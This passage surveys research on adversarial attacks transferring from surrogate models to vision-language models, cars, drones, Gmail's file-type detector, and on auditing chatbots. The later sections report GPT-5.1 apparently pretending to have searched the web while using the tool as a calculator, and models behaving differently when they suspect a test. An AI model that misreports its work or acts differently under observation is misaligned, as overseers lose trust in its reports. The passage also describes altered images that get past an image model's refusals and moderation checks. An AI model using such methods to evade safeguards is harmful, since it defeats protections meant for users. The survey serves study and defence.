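The inner part looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss L on photograph x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The resulting robust network is harder to fool, so one might expect it to be a poor surrogate.

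Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They trained 36 image classifiers this way, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. Testing every pair required too much computation, so they measured transfer from four small surrogate architectures to eight larger targets, with a robust and an ordinary version of each. For each surrogate, they altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing colour values by up to 16, and counted any wrong answer as a success. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower number means better transfer.

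| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust surrogates worked better than ordinary ones on both kinds of target, by 35 percentage points on robust targets but only 6 on ordinary ones. A robust surrogate is therefore a modest improvement for a tester whose target had ordinary training. The robust targets had trained only on changes of up to 2 colour steps, an eighth of the size in this test, so their low accuracy doesn't mean that adversarial training failed at its purpose.

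Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to shared features. They compared the two versions of one network on a photograph of an ostrich, using an attribution method. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Other networks are more likely to use an ostrich's legs than one network's preferred texture, so changes that disrupt the legs should transfer better. This explanation fits the results, but a few heat maps are limited evidence, especially since attribution methods did poorly on planted bugs.

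Inputs found using an ordinary surrogate can also transfer well between closely related models, such as a small and a large DenseNet or a small and a large vision transformer. A tester who knows the target's architecture may therefore do well with an ordinary surrogate from the same family, but a robust surrogate is safer when the architecture is unknown.

### Commercial models that misread a picture

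Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a basic attack that takes plain gradient steps on several public CLIP models. They tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, mostly with ε = 8/255 and 15,000 steps per image.

One experiment altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled each of the other nine. The researchers asked four of the models who was in the picture, leaving out Claude and GPT-5.4 because they refuse to identify people. Grok named the intended person in 54.4 per cent of the 90 cases, Qwen in 48.9, Llama in 35.6 and Gemini in 22.2. All four failed to name the right person in at least 84 per cent of cases, so hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. With ε = 4/255, the models almost never named the intended person.

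In another experiment, the researchers altered eight photographs of historical events to match the words "fake news" and asked each model five times per picture whether it was authentic. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 called the pictures fake in 37.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 per cent and Grok 4.2 in 97.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the identity test provides, because the pictures had in fact been altered. In a separate test, models could tell an altered image from the original by its visible noise, so some of the answers may reflect this noise rather than the target words. Repeating the experiment with photographs altered by the same amount to match unrelated words would separate the two explanations.

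The attack often failed when the picture contained visible text. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models could read the article. Pictures of medicine boxes needed changes four times as large (32/255). Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, while the other models tested called it safe. Long answers sometimes exposed the attack by naming the wrong product. The changes can also be noticeable in high-resolution pictures.

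Nie and colleagues' study, from September 2026, tested more models and chose its targets at random. It paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 target pictures from COCO. The model under test described both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success. With ε = 16/255, the average success rate was 77.1 per cent on ten commercial models and 81.7 per cent on 14 other widely used ones. The table shows how the rate varied with the size of the change for six commercial models.

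| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 81% |
| Grok (version unclear) | 57% | 72% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 80% |

The two studies tested different Claude and Gemini models, which matters when comparing their results. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the models that Nie and colleagues label "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" are the smaller Sonnet and Flash-Lite. Nie and colleagues also list Grok 4.3 in their results tables but Grok 4.1 in their model identifiers. They warn against applying a result from one version to others in the same family. In a smaller experiment that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, longer reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64 per cent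 without reasoning to 70 per cent with high reasoning effort.

The judge is also told to ignore small differences and to give partial credit, 0.5 to 0.7, when two descriptions share a subject but differ in details. In one case, the source was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field. Many models described sheep inside a truck or trailer, and some called the scene surreal or manipulated. The success rate fell as Nie and colleagues raised the threshold, and for many models it approached zero at the highest thresholds. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture may also differ.

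A test with questions about the pictures depends less on this threshold. Six commercial models scored 60.7 per cent on unaltered photographs and 16.1 per cent on altered ones, so the attack disrupted what they recognised.

These rates don't estimate how often the models misread ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues picked suitable sources and targets by hand, partly because some combinations are easier to attack. Nie and colleagues paired theirs at random, which gives a fairer estimate of how often their attack works, but a program still optimised every image, and changes like these are extremely unlikely to arise by accident. In the simplified classifier, random changes of 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.04, compared with 15 for optimised ones.

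### Images meant to change behaviour

Researchers had much less success with images meant to change a model's general behaviour. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and others optimised images to make open models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used in the search but rarely on others, even when two models had the same image encoder. The main exceptions were nearly identical models, such as two versions saved during the same training run.

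The likely explanation is that the two attacks depend on different parts of the model. To make a model misidentify a picture as geese, the search only has to move the picture's representation close to that of real geese. A similar encoder will make the same mistake, and the target's own language model will describe geese as it normally would. No ordinary picture means "comply with every request", so a search for that behaviour has to exploit how a particular language model reacts to an unusual representation. That reaction depends on the language model, its safety training and the layers connecting it to the encoder. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the reliable transfer of misreading attacks to perceptual features that many models share. The studies used different models and measures of success, so they don't test this explanation directly.

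Misreading an image can still change what a model does when its decision depends on that image. Given photographs of ten public figures, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to draw them smoking by a pool. Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs to resemble AI-generated faces, and the model then accepted 86 of 100 requests. In a sample they checked by hand, most of the new pictures clearly showed the original person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check relied on the misleading representation, while the image generator worked from the visible picture.

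Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness in image moderation. Their attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 recognised from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. Because the models no longer recognised most of the pictures as unsafe, the attack didn't need to make them less likely to reject unsafe pictures.

### Text that causes excessive reasoning

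A simpler reason text can transfer is that different models interpret it in much the same way. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, used this to find problems that make reasoning models generate far more text than usual. The extra text raises the operator's costs and can slow the service for other users.

Their search needs only query access. It splits mathematical word problems into statements and a final question, then mixes them. Some changes swap questions or statements between problems, and others delete a statement or add one from elsewhere. One result describes roses in a vase, then asks how many pencils and crayons someone has. The program keeps the problems that score highest on

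f(x) = α · L(x) + (1 − α) · M(x)

L is the length of the model's reasoning, and M is the number of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark a change of mind. The program rescales both within each round so they are comparable, and α sets their relative weight.

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and gave the best problems to four larger models without further changes. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking have public weights, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash are closed. The table shows how many times longer the average output was on these problems than on the original ones. SVAMP and GSM8K contain school arithmetic, and MATH contains competition problems.

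| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (surrogate) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, the paper prints 7.1, but its own averages of 1,259 and 11,697 tokens give 9.3.

The problems therefore transferred to both closed models, though the ratios can exaggerate the effect. On SVAMP, o3's average output grew sevenfold, but only from 117 tokens to 825. When Wang and colleagues ran the search directly on o3, the average reached 3,346. In five of the 12 combinations of target and dataset, however, the transferred problems produced longer outputs than direct search did.

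Small samples probably explain some of this variation. The search works with only ten problems at a time. DeepSeek-R1's average output on the unaltered SVAMP problems was 202 tokens in one experiment and 685 in another, so ratios based on these averages are rough estimates.

It is also unclear how much the search contributes to transfer. An unanswerable question is unanswerable for every model, and earlier researchers had already made models reason for longer by removing a necessary statement by hand. The transfer experiment compares the evolved problems only with the originals. Comparing them with randomly mixed problems as well would show whether evolving problems on a surrogate improves transfer.

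The choice of objective affected transfer to DeepSeek-R1, but not consistently. With α = 0.7, the transferred problems produced longer outputs on all three datasets than problems selected for length alone. With α = 0.5, they did so only on GSM8K.

Other kinds of text may not transfer as well as the evolved problems, which are readable and affect models largely through their meaning. The effect of GCG's gibberish is more likely to depend on how a particular model processes the tokens. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open models also worked on several commercial chatbots, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

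## From a model to a deployed product

Most of the tests described so far measured the output of a single model. A product usually combines a model with other parts. A car has a camera, a program that tracks objects across video frames, and another that decides when to brake. An email service has rules and scanners around its classifiers, and a chatbot may have filters and software tools. These parts can correct the model's error, ignore it or make it worse.

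### What the rest of the system does with an error

A physical pattern must survive printing and photography before it can affect the model. When Casper and colleagues photographed printed patches beside objects, the patches had only a little more than half the effect they had on screen.

The system can also recover after the model fails. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied stop signs with patterns meant to hide them from object detectors. They printed full-size signs, filmed them along a real road from 45 to 4 metres away, and ran four detectors on the video. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign as often as the tested detectors had at each distance. The car also had a tracker, which links detections across frames, and software for planning and control.

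The attacks hid the stop sign from the detectors about 45 per cent of the time on average, and the most effective attack hid it 71.2 per cent of the time. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it.

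The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector, YOLOv2. The table shows how often YOLOv2 found the sign with and without the pattern.

| Distance | Clean sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the share of missed detections, averaged over nine distance ranges (the last row combines four). By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the clean stop sign 66.4 per cent of the time, because it never found it from more than 20 metres away. The pattern added only about 5 percentage points to the miss rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

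These results don't prove that the simulated car was safe. Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks had ignored the car's braking distance, its other software and how the sign's apparent size changes as the car approaches. When they redesigned the attacks to account for these, the share of simulations in which the car ran the stop sign rose by around 70 percentage points.

The rest of the system can also ignore a false detection. In a simulation described in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pedestrian wore a patch designed to make a driving model detect a stop sign. The model detected more stop signs than pedestrians, but the car never stopped for a false sign in any trial with a single pedestrian. It is unclear whether the optimised patch caused the detections, because a picture of a camellia without the patch also made the driving model detect stop signs, even though it had almost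 no effect on the surrogate model.

In other products, the system turns a small error into a larger one. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested consumer drones that follow a person by keeping a box around them in the video. An umbrella with an optimised pattern made the tracker lock onto a small part of the pattern, which shrank the box. The drone then flew closer, apparently because a smaller box normally means that the person is farther away. Two lightweight drones, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir, crashed in 60 and 80 per cent of attempts respectively. For a third drone, the researchers recorded the remote controller's screen to confirm that the shrunken box had caused the approach. Measuring only the final distance would not have ruled out wind or pilot error.

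### Thirty tests on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. These attacks, all meant to hide a real sign, had succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time on average in the original papers, but succeeded only 6.67 per cent of the time on the cars.

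The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations tested, but in the other two they succeeded every time against certain functions, which gives the average of 6.67 per cent. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular car, since an attack that fails on three models may work reliably on the fourth.

The study infers that many commercial systems keep a detected sign and its location in memory until the car has passed it, even if the detector misses the sign in later frames. A hiding attack must therefore work from the moment the sign could first become visible until the car passes, while an attack that creates a false sign may need to work only once.

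In a simplified model, the car checks for the sign at n separate moments, and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability p_i. If the moments are independent,

P(real sign stays hidden) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

Suppose a detector checks for a sign at ten moments during an approach, and an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding a real sign at all ten moments is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, while the chance of making the detector report a false sign at least once is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, which is almost certain. Hiding the sign on 90 per cent of approaches would require a success rate of about 99 per cent at each moment. A false sign that the detector accepts only 20 per cent of the time at each moment would still be reported at least once on 89 per cent of approaches.

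Consecutive video frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same picture. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, both kinds of attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, so sign memory still makes hiding a sign harder, but by less than in the example. Success also varies with distance, and the car may register the sign if the attack is weak at just one range of distances.

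Sign memory can't explain all the failed attacks. One of the four cars showed no evidence of sign memory and still resisted every attack. Researchers usually develop such attacks on public detectors, so the patterns may not have transferred to that car's model. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to the car's software.

### Earlier and later tests on vehicles

The simplified model predicts that attacks that create a false sign should work better than attacks that hide a real one. Ma, Wang and colleagues later tested false signs on real cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used an image generator to make posters that resemble graffiti or advertising but that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign. They then drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each test condition. The cars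 displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing, in 97 per cent of runs.

After each run, the researchers moved the car away from the site to clear its memory, so that one success could not carry over into the next run and inflate the rate. The test covered only two brands on one sunny afternoon. A run counted as a success if the sign appeared on a screen, whether or not the car would have acted on it.

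Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while signs made with older methods never did. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised their sign from 30 metres away and an older one only from about 15. This suggests that one detection is enough to put a sign on the display, but that a detection must come early enough to affect driving.

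If a driver would also take the poster for a stop sign, the car has made no mistake, so the study tested the posters on people. Of 121 participants, 21 per cent thought the poster contained a real stop sign, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary stop sign.

The study also suggests that poor transfer contributed to the earlier failures on cars. In digital tests, a sign made with an older pixel-level method fooled its own surrogate 98.6 per cent of the time, but fooled each of seven other detectors at most 20.4 per cent of the time. The new method's success rate averaged 82.7 per cent across the same eight detectors. Because the two vehicle studies differ in the attack method as well as the kind of failure, comparing them can't show how much sign memory matters.

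Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested for a third kind of failure, in which the car misreads a real sign. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they used classifiers they had trained themselves to alter speed limit signs. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from different angles and kept those that fooled a second classifier in more than 90 per cent of the photographs. After further selection by hand, they printed some of the signs and drove a production car past them on a test track.

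About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The rate would probably have been much lower as a share of all 1,500 candidates. It also depends on what counts as fooling the car. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car's sign recognition froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted a sign as unsuccessful if the car did not react to it, but the NDSS study would have counted that as a success because it was testing whether signs could be hidden.

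The security company McAfee showed that altering a speed limit sign could make a car accelerate. Its researchers first designed stickers that caused errors in their own classifier, then tested them on two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The stickers worked, so the researchers removed them one at a time and found that a single short strip of tape was enough to make the system read a limit of 35 miles per hour as 85. With one cruise control feature on, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

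The final result therefore didn't depend on the optimised pattern. The search had led the researchers to a weakness that anyone could describe and reproduce, as copy/paste tests do for image classifiers. If they had tested only the original stickers, the failure would have seemed to require an unusual, carefully designed pattern.

*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported McAfee's findings in February 2020. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about them about three months or more earlier. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing system, but Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem. In very limited tests, the tape did not fool a 2020 car with the newest version.

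Researchers have since fooled other products. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-assistance system issue a false notification. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* (2026) describes a patterned wrap that kept Flock surveillance cameras from recognising a Toyota as a car.

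### A small model that many scanners depended on

A car's detector gets many chances to find a sign, but in other products a single decision by a model determines what happens next. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found such a model in Gmail (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

Gmail checks attachments for malicious software, but running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow. It first does a quick check for known threats, then uses several file-type detectors to choose a specialised scanner for the file. One of these detectors is a small neural network called Magika. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the file may bypass the PDF scanner, a much better model that might have detected the malware.

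Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail was using the same weights, so outsiders had white-box access to part of a closed product. The researchers adapted greedy coordinate gradient search, the token-swapping method, to replace bytes in a file. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however large, so a few changed bytes make up a noticeable share of its input.

Changing five bytes of a file misled Magika 90 per cent of the time when the researchers ignored whether the altered file would still work. When they required the file to remain valid, they had to change 13 bytes to reach the same rate across seven common formats. With no limit on the number of changes, they succeeded every time.

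The 90 per cent figure applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. To test the full product, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to their own account, with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail delivered it, but only under special conditions, because other rules also influence which scanner receives a file. The recipient's computer might also have trouble opening the altered file. The delivery proves that the complete chain can fail, but one file isn't enough to estimate how often.

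Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence. The simplest was to keep the public model but use a retrained version in Gmail. With ten bytes changed, this cut the attack's success rate from about 90 to 35 per cent, but an attacker could regain most of that difference by training several surrogates and searching on all of them at once. Training Magika on altered files made small attacks harder but reduced its accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99 to 97 per cent when the training used changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90 per cent with 15. Even a small loss of accuracy matters for a service that handles so many files.

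The chosen defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't predict how a changed byte will alter the model's input, so patterns found on a surrogate model rarely work on the protected one. More rounds would hide the input better but would also make it harder for the model to recognise file types.

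With this defence, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20 per cent of the time. In one test, the attacker trained 512 surrogates with different keys. Some of the remaining errors may not come from transfer, since changing many bytes at random also misleads the model. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers report that none of their attacks still work on it. This is a confirmed case of such a search leading to a change in a widely used product.

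The protection is limited, because someone who obtained the new weights and the key could still search directly, and an attacker with a large budget could try many queries. Keeping the weights secret also prevents outside testers from using the method that revealed the flaw. Nasr and colleagues consider this a drawback, because the public release of Magika made their study possible.

Very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to cause harm through a production system. The usual explanation is that they have easier methods, such as putting tape on a speed limit sign or trying random changes until one works. A tester should therefore check whether a simpler change causes the same failure, since it is more likely to occur in practice, whether by accident or on purpose.

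### Simulated conversations and real ones

When an investigator model tests a chatbot, it usually invents the user and the situation as well as the messages. Even if the chatbot fails, the failure may be rare in practice because the situation seldom arises. For one kind of situation,

failures per conversation = P(situation occurs) × P(failure | situation)

Suppose an audit of the recycling plant's chatbot finds that it abandons correct advice in 40 per cent of conversations in which the resident objects twice. If residents object twice in one of every 2,000 real conversations, and the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day, it will give in about four times a day. If they do so in only one of every two million, it will give in about once every 250 days. The audit result is the same in both cases because it measures only how often the chatbot gives in after two objections.

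The second factor can also be wrong if the target recognises the test. A judge could usually distinguish even the more realistic audits described earlier from real use. A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would with a real user, so a tester can't correct the result by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

A high realism score makes it more likely that the model would behave the same way if the situation really occurred, but it doesn't measure how many users will encounter that situation. A conversation that nobody can distinguish from a real one might depict something that happens once in ten years, while a clumsy scenario can reveal a common failure.

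There is little direct evidence that behaviours found in simulated conversations also occur in real use. Developers can look for it by starting with real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations in which it removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, had a model write a new answer at the end of each, and checked the new answers for misbehaviour. Because the users' messages are real, they contain few of the clues that reveal an invented scenario, and models were much less likely to treat these conversations as tests than they were with conventional evaluations.

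The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. Few testers would have thought to write a scenario for this problem. OpenAI traced it to a training fault that had rewarded superficial use of the tool. The behaviour also occurred in the deployed model, so the finding is stronger evidence about real use than a high score in an invented conversation.

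Replaying real conversations also lets a developer put an upper limit on how often failures occur, which an audit can't do. If a developer replays 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failure, the earlier rule of 3/n gives an upper limit of about 0.003 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a chatbot with 20,000 conversations a day, that is an average of at most about 0.6 failures a day. The limit again assumes that future conversations resemble past ones.

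That assumption often fails when a new model can do more than the old one, because users will give it new tasks. The earlier answers in each conversation also came from an older model, and the user might have replied differently to the new one. Conversations in which the model used software tools are harder to replay, because a web page may have changed and the test must not send an email or delete a file a second time.

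Replay is also a poor way to find failures that depend on a trigger no user has typed. An investigator can deliberately look for unusual situations, and a developer can then search real conversations for similar ones to estimate how often they occur. Outside testers seldom have the records needed to make this estimate, so they usually have to rely on the developer's.
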